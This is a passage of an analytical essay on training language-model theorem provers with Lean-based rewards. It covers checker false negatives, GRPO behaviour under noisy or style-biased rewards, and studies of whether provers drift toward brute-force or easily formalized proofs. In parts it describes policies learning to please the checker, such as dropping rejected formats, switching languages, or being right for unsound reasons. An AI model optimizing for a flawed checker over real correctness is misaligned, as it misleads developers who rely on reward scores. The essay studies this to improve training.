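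On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 1.2% of problems fully correct with the original wording and 12.7% with one of the free rewrites. That is an increase from 3 problems to 31, which is too large to be chance. ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with the same rewrite, a difference of only nine problems, and some of that may be random variation between single outputs. When Gui and colleagues drew eight outputs per input, wording still had a small but consistent effect.

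No wording was best for every model. Numbered steps helped Goedel-Prover-V2-8B (from 1.2% to 4.1%) but hurt ProofBridge. ProofBridge beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original proofs but lost to it on all four rewrites, so comparing formalizers on only one wording can lead to choosing the wrong one.

Smaller edits can matter too. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) wrote 60 rules that each change one feature of a theorem statement, for example by replacing "if" with "whenever". They applied the rules to the statements of 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 competition problems, but not to proofs, and compared each model's Lean output before and after.

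In the main result, the two outputs were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and the source of the problems. For undergraduate theorems, the rate was 25.1% after "if" was changed to "whenever". When a rule renamed a concept in a competition problem, the rate was 5%, but the sample was only 20 pairs.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues say they count code that doesn't compile as not equivalent, yet they report 49.5% equivalence for GPT-5.4 on undergraduate theorems, where both outputs compiled in only 9.7% of pairs. Identical broken code may have counted as equivalent. The compile rates are more informative, and the last column below is derived from them.

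| Model and problems | Original compiled | Reworded compiled | Both compiled | Only one compiled, among pairs with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, undergraduate | 12.3% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, undergraduate | 11.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 28% |
| o4-mini, competition | 21.7% | 21.6% | 16.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, competition | 15.8% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 15% |

Rewording the statements barely changed how many compiled but did change which ones, so it acted more like noise than a penalty on a particular style. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to rewording than o4-mini. In one pair, the model o1 correctly used Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup` for "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", but wrote `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist, for "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple".

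Another pair shows how easily a convention gets lost. The exercise is to prove that the residues modulo n, for n > 1, are not a group under multiplication. With the original wording, o3 wrote this conclusion:

```lean
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))
```

After "Prove that" became "We show that", o3 instead wrote that some residue has no multiplicative inverse. The first version denies that any group structure exists on the n residues, which is false because addition provides one. The second is true, since 0 has no inverse, and it is the reason the residues are not a group under multiplication. Feng and colleagues treat the first version as correct, because it matches the benchmark's reference, and the second as too weak. A correct informal proof of this exercise could therefore never pass against the reference statement.

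Both studies vary the wording and keep the mathematics fixed. DSP+ provides a little evidence about the form of the argument, because its default prompt asks for drafts with one equation per step and no explanation. When Cao and colleagues dropped that requirement, the system solved slightly more problems when allowed many attempts. Bare equations were therefore no advantage on miniF2F, but much of that benchmark is algebra and number theory, where even free drafts probably contain many equations. None of these experiments compares two different arguments for the same theorem, as the domino example does.

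### Failed translations and finished projects

In *Scaling Natural-Language Graph-Based Test Time Compute for Automated Theorem Proving*, Li, Knappe and colleagues (2025) examined failures of their system, KG-Prover, by hand. KG-Prover retrieves related theorems from a graph built from the website ProofWiki, has a general language model write an informal proof, and gives that proof to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to translate into Lean. In about 35% of the failures, the informal proof was largely valid but the Lean version was wrong. They attribute these errors to shortcuts such as "it follows that" and "by symmetry", omitted hypotheses, ambiguous references to theorems, and badly translated inductions and algebra.

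This 35% is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct proofs that are rejected, could be much higher. With o1-mini as the writer, KG-Prover solved about 31% of miniF2F and 7% of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems. If 35% of the failures on each benchmark had valid informal proofs, as did all the successes, the false-negative rate would be about 44% on miniF2F and 82% on ProofNet.

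The 35% figure is rough. Li and colleagues don't say how many failures they read or give a count for each cause, and "largely valid" could include proofs with real mistakes. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is also an old formalizer. The analysis makes it plausible that symmetry arguments and similar shortcuts often fail, but it can't show that they fail more often than other steps.

Finished formalizations show what is needed to get past such obstacles. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,160 places where the Lean code in 171 research projects departs from its informal source. It sorts these departures into 17 types, and one place can have several. The table lists six of the types, with examples of how each could appear in the chessboard proof.

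| Type of departure | Places | Example for the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Added proof detail | 319 | Show that a domino's two squares are different |
| Different proof strategy | 175 | Replace the colouring with linear equations |
| Different representation | 109 | Replace black and white with −1 and 1 |
| Changed hypothesis | 97 | State that the dominoes do not overlap |
| Added case analysis | 76 | Treat horizontal and vertical dominoes separately |
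| Correction of the source | 53 | Fix a miscount of the squares |

Added detail is the most common type, which fits the domino example. A pipeline that compares proofs might reject the code in the 175 cases where the strategy changed. The counts don't measure how likely any particular style is to fail, because they exclude places where Lean and the source agree and projects that people abandoned.

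When Khaitan and colleagues told models which types of departure from the source were needed, scores changed by only a few points, in no consistent direction. Training one model on Lean code from places where the Lean departs from the source raised the share of proofs it completed from 11.2% to 20.4%. However, there was no comparison with code from places where the Lean follows the source, so the model may have benefited just from seeing more research-level Lean.

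### Telling a gap from a routine detail

A defender of Lean-based rewards could reply that a proof which resists formalization may have a gap that the policy should learn to fill. This is sometimes right. The 53 corrections in finished projects were places where the source needed repair. The AMC solution is also a weaker proof than it looks. Cao and colleagues note that it "lacks full formal rigor", since the problem was multiple choice.

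Symmetry arguments can hide real mistakes too. Suppose a policy is proving an inequality about a²b + b²c + c²a and assumes without loss of generality that a ≤ b ≤ c. The expression is 2 at (0, 1, 2) but 4 at (2, 1, 0), so reordering the variables can change it. The proof can assume that a is the smallest, because the expression stays the same when all three variables rotate, but it can't also assume that b ≤ c. The second goal that `wlog` creates would expose the mistake.

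Resistance to formalization is usually weak evidence of a gap in the proof. In the finished projects, formalizers added detail six times as often as they corrected the source. Faulty proofs are probably more common than this ratio suggests, because a project is less likely to be finished if its source proof has a fatal gap. Still, even highly rigorous informal proofs omit large amounts of logical detail, as Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines*.

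The fault can also lie in the Lean statement. The next problem in the same AMC contest is to find the digit sum of the number n that satisfies log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n). The answer is 13, because n = 256. DSP+ split its proof into 12 subgoals and couldn't prove two of them. One used the rule for the logarithm of a quotient, which in Mathlib requires log₄ n to be nonzero. A mathematician would take that for granted, because log₄ n appears inside another logarithm. But the Lean statement required only that n be positive, and n = 1 satisfies the equation in Lean, where both sides become 0. This made the theorem false, so Cao and colleagues fixed it by requiring n > 1. They found eight faulty statements in miniF2F by looking at subgoals that DSP+ couldn't prove.

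A fairer test judges the step without relying on whether a Lean proof succeeds. A reviewer writes the step as a separate claim, lists what the proof has established so far and which standard theorems its intended readers may use, and then looks for a counterexample to the claim. If one exists, the proof contains an error. If the reviewer finds none, a reader at the intended level tries to write out the missing lines. The step is a routine detail if those lines follow from the list by standard moves, and a gap if the reader needs a further assumption or an idea that the proof doesn't supply.

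By this test, counting colours domino by domino is a routine detail, and the false symmetry assumption is an error. The verdict on the AMC solution depends on what the writer included. A reader can easily complete the proof if the writer mentions that one curve rises while the other falls on each branch, but the main idea is missing if the writer only notes five crossings in a drawing. The test also depends on the audience, since a step that is routine in a research paper may be the main thing a first-year exercise is meant to teach.

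Lean can't perform this test alone, because formalizers often fill gaps themselves. Gui and colleagues deleted the justification of one substantive step from each proof but kept the step's conclusion. They deleted only reasoning that the original proof had spelled out, to avoid testing details that writers usually omit. On miniF2F, the seven formalizers supplied their own derivation in 57% to 86% of the cases with a clear outcome. A reader could restore some of the deleted reasoning in one line, so not every deletion would count as a gap under the test above. But a pipeline with these formalizers could reward a proof that lacks a necessary argument and reject the two-line colouring proof over a misnamed lemma.

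## What wrongful rejection does to a policy, in theory

A policy can still learn from a checker that rejects a quarter of all correct proofs, as long as every correct proof is equally likely to be rejected. If the wrongful rejections fall mainly on one kind of proof, training moves the policy towards the proofs that pass most often, even if they are less often correct.

### When every correct proof runs the same risk

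Let r be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. Let ρ0 be the false-positive rate, or the share of incorrect proofs that the checker accepts, and ρ1 the false-negative rate. An incorrect proof then earns ρ0 on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases in one formula:

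expected reward = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)r

The factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is the difference in expected reward between correct and incorrect proofs. The constant ρ0 has no effect in GRPO, because it raises every answer's expected reward equally and GRPO subtracts the group's average. If a checker accepts no incorrect proofs and rejects 28% of correct ones, as in the LeanPRM sample, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.72. Training still favors correct proofs, but less strongly. It would favor incorrect proofs if ρ0 + ρ1 exceeded 1, which can't happen without false positives.

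*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a whole GRPO training run as a competition among a few recurring kinds of answer. Kinds that receive more reward than average tend to become more common, and the others become rarer. With uniform errors and a positive gap, the share of incorrect answers always falls towards zero. Errors therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and a gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

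The delay can be much worse than that near the end of training. In the same model, after t training steps, the share of incorrect answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, but only 1/t with any false negatives. Cutting the remaining errors a hundredfold therefore multiplies the training time by about 10 with a perfect checker and by about 100 with false negatives. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When almost every answer is correct, a perfect checker produces nearly identical rewards, so the division magnifies the few errors. Random rejections keep the standard deviation high, so the division magnifies those errors less.

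Real training runs also stop long before the theoretical end point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 on Python problems after training with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Tolerance for reward errors also varies between models. In another study the synthesis covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

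### When the risk depends on the style of proof

The ranking of proofs can change if ρ1 differs between styles. Suppose, for example, that a policy can prove the theorems in its training set in two ways, and the checker never accepts an incorrect proof.

| Style | Correct | Accepted when correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 90% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Computational | 60% | 80% | 0.48 |

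The insightful style is far more reliable but earns little more than half as much. Training therefore favours computation. Suppose the insightful share of the policy's proofs falls from 80% to 20%:

| Insightful share | Mean reward | Truly correct | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.312 | 84% | 63% |
| 20% | 0.438 | 66% | 34% |

The developers would see the reward rise by 40%. If they audited the checker before and after training, they would also see its false-negative rate fall by almost half, because the policy now writes fewer of the proofs that the checker tends to reject. They would notice the drop in correctness only if someone graded a sample of all the proofs, including the rejected ones.

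The two styles earn the same reward if the checker accepts 0.48/0.9, or about 53%, of correct insightful proofs. More generally, the insightful style earns less whenever its acceptance rate is less than two thirds of the computational style's, because computational proofs are correct two thirds as often. False positives raise the break-even rate because the computational style produces more incorrect proofs that the checker could accept. If the checker accepted 10% of incorrect proofs in both styles, the rewards would be 0.28 for the insightful style and 0.52 for the computational style, and the break-even rate would rise to 57%.

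Throughout this example, the checker accepts correct proofs at a higher overall rate than incorrect ones. At the start, it accepts 37% of correct proofs and no incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues' guarantee still fails, because it assumes that every kind of correct answer is equally likely to be accepted.

The fall in correctness also depends on the assumption that the policy changes its mix of styles but gets no better at either. In practice it might well improve, since correct proofs earn more than incorrect ones within each style. If its computational proofs went from 60% to 82.5% correct during the shift, overall correctness would end at 84%, where it began. The predicted change in style is therefore firmer than the predicted fall in correctness. Even a correct insightful proof earns only 0.30 on average, below the starting mean of 0.312, so training would discourage it.

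A style can also disappear without any bias in the checker. In Rad and colleagues' model, if all correct kinds of answer earn the same reward, the most common kind at the start displaces the rest. A policy that begins with mostly computational proofs could lose its insightful ones for that reason alone. In the invented example, the insightful style starts out more common, but the checker's bias is strong enough to reverse that. Many pipelines also penalize the policy for moving far from its starting model, which could stop the shift partway.

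### What happens inside one group

The same effect appears in a single GRPO group. Suppose the policy writes eight proofs of the chessboard theorem. Six are correct colouring arguments, one is a correct computation and one is wrong, and the formalizer succeeds only with the computation. The computation gets a reward of 1 and the other seven proofs get 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The computation then has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the six correct colouring proofs get the same penalty as the wrong proof.

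If the formalizer fails on the computation too, all eight rewards are 0. Their average is also 0, so every proof's score is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. When each proof independently has a chance q of earning the reward, the chance that a group of n proofs earns nothing is

(1 − q)^n.

Suppose half of the policy's proofs on some topic are correct, and the formalizer gets 5% of those correct proofs through Lean. Then q, the chance that a proof earns reward, is 0.025, and 82% of groups of eight earn nothing. With a perfect checker, fewer than 1% would. If Mathlib lacks the theory that a topic needs and the formalizer can't build it, q is 0 and every group earns nothing. All of DeepSeek-R1's Lean attempts on FATE-H failed, so every group of them would also have earned nothing.

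Such groups are more common than the formula predicts when rejections cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of that. They also cite a language-model verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The policy can therefore receive almost no reward on whole topics even when the average false-negative rate is modest.

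The policy's ability on a topic without reward may still improve or decline, because training on other topics changes the same network, but the reward no longer guides it. Some pipelines also discard every group whose rewards are all equal, as Gupta and Joshi note of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This saves computation, but the filter can't distinguish topics the policy can't do from topics Lean can't check, so it removes both.

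Wrongful rejections can change the policy even on problems it has already mastered. If all eight proofs in a group are correct, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. If the checker instead rejects 28% of correct proofs at random, about 93% of these groups contain at least one rejection, so the policy keeps changing. The effects of random rejections cancel out over time, but those of style-dependent rejections don't. Because every proof in the group is correct, all of the systematic change then comes from style, and it can continue after the policy has nothing left to learn about correctness.

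### False negatives in final-answer checking

Several groups have studied false negatives in a simpler setting, where a checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used rule-based checker that can fail when, for example, an answer contains words or expresses an interval as an inequality. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. The checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake.

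The 38% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The false-negative rate, meaning the share of correct answers that were rejected, could be much lower. It would be about 10% if every answer the checker accepted was correct.

Xu and colleagues also observed all-rejected groups when they trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, with eight answers per question. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while language-model graders found none for 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the policy gave at least one correct answer but received no signal. The difference narrowed later in training. This result should carry over to Lean, since GRPO treats a group of zeros the same way whatever caused them.

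TinyV is a small model trained to recover the lost rewards by reviewing every answer that the rule-based checker rejected. It was tested on questions chosen because the checker had wrongly rejected answers to them, so the measured benefit is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

| Policy and reward | Hard-to-check answers | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
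| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement came on a benchmark of answers that are hard to check with rules. The false negatives had done little harm elsewhere, so an average over many benchmarks could hide the harm. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B only on questions with easily checked answers, and it scored 53.0% on the hard-to-check benchmark, worse than when it was trained on hard-to-check questions with the faulty rules. The two question sets may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to drop problems just because a checker handles them badly.

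In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals using a checker that rejected correct answers if they used the code for a displayed formula. The models first stopped using that format, then learned normally and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when another version of the checker rejected correct answers written in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

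These experiments confirm that a policy can learn to avoid a form that the checker rejects. This does little damage in arithmetic, because the calculation is the same in any format. With Lean, the rejected form may be a colouring or symmetry argument, and avoiding it changes the mathematical argument itself. The effect should have the same direction with Lean, but there is no reason to expect the recovery to be as complete.

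*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) describes an audit that finds false negatives without human grading. The audit applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes, such as adding a full stop, cannot affect the meaning, so any rejection of the new version is certainly wrong. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that preserved meaning. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's wrong rejections. Another checker never rejected an equivalent answer when it reached a verdict, but it crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers.

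Xin did no training runs, and the rates can't be applied to Lean, since comparing two short answers is much simpler than translating a proof. An auditor could still use the method by taking an informal proof that the pipeline accepted, renaming its variables or reordering two independent lemmas, and submitting it again. The auditor would need to submit each version several times, because a formalizer's output varies. This audit would test only the effect of changing how an argument is presented. A colouring proof uses a different argument from a computation, so someone would still have to judge whether it is correct.

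### Why an average correction leaves the bias in place

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the rewards for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

(R − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect answers (ρ0 = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ1 = 0.2). The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one, so correct answers average 1 and incorrect answers average 0. The forward correction needs only ρ1. It weights accepted answers by ρ1 (0.2) and rejected answers by ρ1 − 1 (−0.8). Correct answers then average 0 and incorrect ones −0.7, so the policy learns by moving away from its errors.

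Both corrections only rescale and shift the reward. GRPO would undo them when it normalizes rewards within a group, so Cai and colleagues skip the normalization.

They tested the forward correction on four models, using a rule-based checker's natural errors. A small language model reviewed about 10% of the rejected answers to estimate ρ1. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based reward alone. Simply restoring the reward to answers the reviewer approved gave lower averages than the rule-based reward alone for three of the four models. That seems to conflict with the TinyV results, but TinyV reviewed every rejected answer. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's normalization, so part of their improvement may come from that change.

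Another of their experiments appears to show that the corrections can handle bias. The checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

The two-style example shows why this doesn't solve the problem for Lean. At the start, the checker accepts 37% of all correct proofs, so the backward correction divides every reward by about 0.37.

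| Style | True correctness | Reward | Reward after the average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Computational | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.29 |

The corrected rewards have the right average, 0.84, but still rank the styles in the wrong order. The forward correction fails in the same way. Any correction that stretches and shifts all rewards equally keeps them in the same order, however accurate the estimate of the average ρ1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when errors depend on features such as style. Their benchmarks counted right answers whatever the format, so the better scores don't show that the models kept using the formats the checker often rejected.

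Gupta and Joshi describe a related failure in one study where the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes. The forward correction didn't help, even with the true error rates.

A separate correction for each style would work in principle. Dividing the insightful reward by 0.3 and the computational reward by 0.8 recovers the true values, 0.90 and 0.60. But the developers would have to sort proofs by style, grade a sample of each style to estimate its acceptance rate, and repeat this as the policy changed. An accepted insightful proof would count as 3.33 and an accepted computational one as 1.25, so a few lucky acceptances could cause large updates. The policy could also increase its reward by making a computational proof look insightful to the sorter. And if the pipeline accepts none of the correct proofs in a style, there is no reward to scale up, so the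 developers would need another way to judge those proofs.

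## Whether training favours arguments that are easy to formalize

In theory, a policy should drift towards the kinds of proof that Lean accepts most often. The closest studies measured other things, such as final answers, the soundness of written reasoning, or the number of different proofs a model writes, and their results are mixed. Some models trained to write Lean reason poorly in prose, but in one training run on logic puzzles, a reward that depended on formal checks of each step made the written reasoning much sounder.

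### What would show a shift

Suppose researchers train two copies of a policy on the same theorems for the same number of steps. The first copy is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. Mathematicians judge the second copy's prose proofs directly, but the researchers withhold the reward from a random share of the correct ones. They set this share to match the share of correct proofs that Lean rejects in the first run. Correct proofs then go unrewarded at the same rate in both runs, but only in the Lean run can that rate depend on the kind of argument.

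Before, during and after training, both copies would prove a fixed set of theorems that have several known proofs, like the chessboard theorem. Experts who don't know which copy wrote a proof would record its style, then grade its soundness and insight separately, because a long case check can be sound without explaining anything and a colouring argument can have the right idea despite a mistake. They would need to read all the proofs, including those that earned no reward, because the accepted ones overrepresent styles that are easy to formalize even before training.

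If, for example, colouring arguments fell from 60% to 20% of the proofs in the Lean run but only to 50% in the other run, Lean's uneven rejections would explain about 30 points of the 40-point drop. The grades would show whether the change made the proofs better or worse.

Experts can sort proofs in this way, as Jiang and colleagues did on a tiny scale when they read 16 attempts at one FATE-X problem about field extensions. They found three routes. The most common was the textbook construction, another showed that a suitable extension must exist because a certain group is infinite, and a third used roots of unity. The experts judged that all three could work, although the model made mistakes in the two less common ones. Repeating this count on many problems, before and after training, would measure style directly.

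### The claim that Lean rewards punish deep reasoning

Liang and colleagues at Tencent argue that Lean rewards make provers worse at mathematics. Models such as Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 earn a reward whenever Lean accepts their code, whatever method they used. According to Liang and colleagues, the models therefore learn to split a theorem into trivial pieces that automated tactics can finish, and stop using the deeper reasoning they were capable of before.

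Their first example is Kimina-Prover's solution to a problem from an American high-school contest. The product of three consecutive positive integers is 8 times their sum, and the task is to find the sum of their squares. Kimina-Prover calls the smallest number a and uses `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, to show that a is at most 6. It then finds a with one line:

```lean
interval_cases a <;> omega
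```

The `interval_cases` tactic splits the proof into the cases a = 1 to a = 6, and `omega` rules out every value except 4. The numbers are therefore 4, 5 and 6, and their squares add up to 77.

A more illuminating proof starts from the middle number m. The product (m − 1)m(m + 1) is 8 times the sum 3m, so dividing by m gives m² − 1 = 24 and m = 5. The same argument gives m² = 3k + 1 whenever the product is k times the sum.

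Kimina-Prover's code proves that a = 4 by checking all six possibilities, though Liang and colleagues call the claim a lucky guess. The proof is sound but doesn't explain much, and a student in a timed contest might well check every case too.

Their second example is Problem 1 of the 2019 IMO, which asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers with

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)).

Gemini 2.5 Pro broke this into a sensible series of lemmas. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0). Setting b = 0 and comparing the results gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0). Substituting both into the original equation gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), so f(x) = cx + f(0) for some constant c. A final substitution leaves only f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + f(0).

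In three attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 substituted long lists of values into the equation and passed the results to tactics such as `linarith` and `omega`. It never isolated the additive pattern that makes the problem easy.

The contrast is striking, but these examples can't show its cause. Gemini and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are different models, and Gemini's prompt asked for meaningful milestones and warned against trivial splits such as case analysis. Its strategic style was partly a response to those instructions. The examples also don't include DeepSeek-Prover-V2's work from before its Lean training, so it may already have used brute force on such problems.

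Another observation by Liang and colleagues weakens their explanation. They compared Gemini's lemmas with official IMO solutions and found that Gemini was good at breaking problems down systematically but rarely found the single surprising idea that many human solutions depend on. Gemini is a general model, not a specialized Lean prover, so Lean rewards are not needed to explain a lack of ingenuity.

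### Informal ability after training on Lean

Liang and colleagues also compared a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model it was built from. Both solved ordinary problems in prose from the MATH benchmark and the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest.

| Test | Before Lean training | After Lean training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
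| AIME 2024, pass@4 | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse on every measure. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 5.7-point drop at pass@1 amounts to fewer than two problems. The drop on MATH is harder to dismiss because that benchmark is much larger.

This is evidence that specializing in Lean made the model lose some general ability. It is weaker evidence against Lean rewards in particular. The model's full name includes "Distill", which suggests it learned at least partly by imitating a larger prover's output. Any narrow training can also make a model forget other skills, and there was no comparison with a copy trained equally hard on something else. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they can't show whether the model's arguments became more computational.

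A comparison by Jiang and colleagues partly makes up for the missing control. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek-R1 and the general model DeepSeek-V3 all started from the same base model. On FATE-H, 40% of V3's informal proofs were correct, compared with 39% for Prover-V2 and 71% for R1.

Lean training therefore didn't leave Prover-V2 noticeably worse than V3, although the Kimina result might suggest it would. But it brought none of the improvement that R1 shows. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between R1 and Prover-V2 to "effective reflection", the ability to find and repair flaws in one's own argument. Prover-V2 often changed direction without identifying the flaw.

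Prover-V2's attempt to prove that no group of order 56 is simple is typical. If such a group has eight subgroups of order 7, they contain 48 elements of order 7. The other eight elements must then form the group's only subgroup of order 8, which is therefore normal. Prover-V2 reached this argument early, left it for a slightly different count, tried a third approach, and then went back to counting. In another case, it misinterpreted Mathlib's definition of the height of an ideal and concluded that the theorem was false.

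R1 and Prover-V2 also differ in training data, amount of training and prompts, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure the effect of Lean rewards. Jiang and colleagues raise the possibility that Prover-V2's training caused its poor reflection, but leave testing it to future work.

A prompt experiment on FATE-X shows that asking a model for Lean can affect its mathematics without any training. Asking R1 for Lean lowered its informal accuracy from 43% to 33%. When R1 was given the Lean statement but wrote only prose, 39% of its proofs were correct. Seeing the formal statement thus accounts for about four points of the drop, and having to write code accounts for about six.

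With one attempt at each of 100 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance. The prompt that produced the 43% was also the only one that told R1 a human expert would grade its work for rigor.

The most direct sign of a preference for arguments that are easy to formalize comes from the models' own reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which a model had a valid informal proof, assessed it as badly suited to Lean, and searched for another. Critics of Lean rewards predict this change of style, although here it happened within a single answer. Jiang and colleagues say such cases were few but don't give a count. A reward could make this occasional choice habitual, but only if the alternative proofs passed more often.

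### Three rewards compared on logic puzzles

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) came closer to a controlled experiment in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on the same logic puzzles with three different rewards. A typical puzzle has premises such as "everyone who has moral courage will stand up for their principles", and the model must decide whether a statement about a particular person is true or false.

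The first reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. For the second, the model explained its reasoning in prose and then wrote a complete Lean proof. The third, which Chen and colleagues call PRoSFI, required a structured list of steps instead of Lean code. Each step contained a conclusion in logical notation, the rule that produced it, and the premises or earlier steps it used (at most four). A separate prover then checked whether each conclusion followed.

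For example, suppose Hattie has moral courage and will gain her community's respect if she stands up for her principles. The model's first entry would be that she stands up for her principles, which follows from her courage. Its second would be that she gains respect, which follows from the first. The model only has to state these conclusions precisely, because the prover finds the formal proof of each one.

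Both formal methods used the same reward scale. The model got 1 if its answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if only the answer was right, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with eight responses per puzzle.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 64 hard puzzles and on 128 harder ones, called Extra, that were unlike the training set. They counted a response as sound if its answer was right and the language model GPT-OSS-120B found no error in the reasoning.

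| Training method | Hard: right answers | Hard: sound | Extra: right answers | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Direct Lean | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Structured steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The model trained on answers alone was usually right for bad reasons, partly because every question had only two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time.

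Direct Lean did little to solve the problem. The model earned full reward on 13.77% of its responses to the hard puzzles and 4.35% on Extra. When its code compiled, the proof was often a single call to `simp` that had little to do with the written reasoning, so it confirmed the conclusion but not the model's argument for it.

Chen and colleagues write that direct Lean lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with the answer-only reward. Their results show this only for Extra. On the hard puzzles, direct Lean raised accuracy by one point and soundness by 11. The paper gives a single figure for each method without error bars, so small differences may not mean much.

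The figures also imply that sound reasoning often did not earn full reward under direct Lean. On the hard puzzles, 33.1% of responses were sound but only 13.8% earned full reward. Even if every fully rewarded response was sound, 58% of the sound responses did not earn full reward. The same calculation gives 58% for Extra. These responses still received 0.3, but so did responses that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The direct-Lean reward therefore came mostly from the answer, which may explain why its results are so close to those of the answer-only reward.

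Structured steps worked far better, more than tripling soundness on the hard puzzles without reducing accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. After training on puzzles with three to seven characters, 80.9% of responses to eight-character puzzles were sound, compared with 47.9% for the answer-only reward.

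Chen and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-120B's judgments by reading ten responses from each of the answer-only and structured-step models. They agreed with it about all ten from the answer-only model, and thought it slightly too strict about two from the structured-step model. This agreement is reassuring, but 20 responses is a small sample. The structured-step prompt also told the model to make its inferences as small as possible, which might improve the reasoning even without a formal reward. A run with the same prompt and an answer-only reward would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the formal reward.

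The experiment can't test for a trade-off between ease of formalization and insight, because an argument that is easy to formalize is nearly always the best argument on its puzzles. The puzzles came with exact translations into logic, needed no Mathlib theorems, and could be solved by chaining simple inferences. In the chessboard problem, by contrast, the colouring proof is sound and illuminating but harder to translate than a calculation.

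### Rare proofs and long proofs

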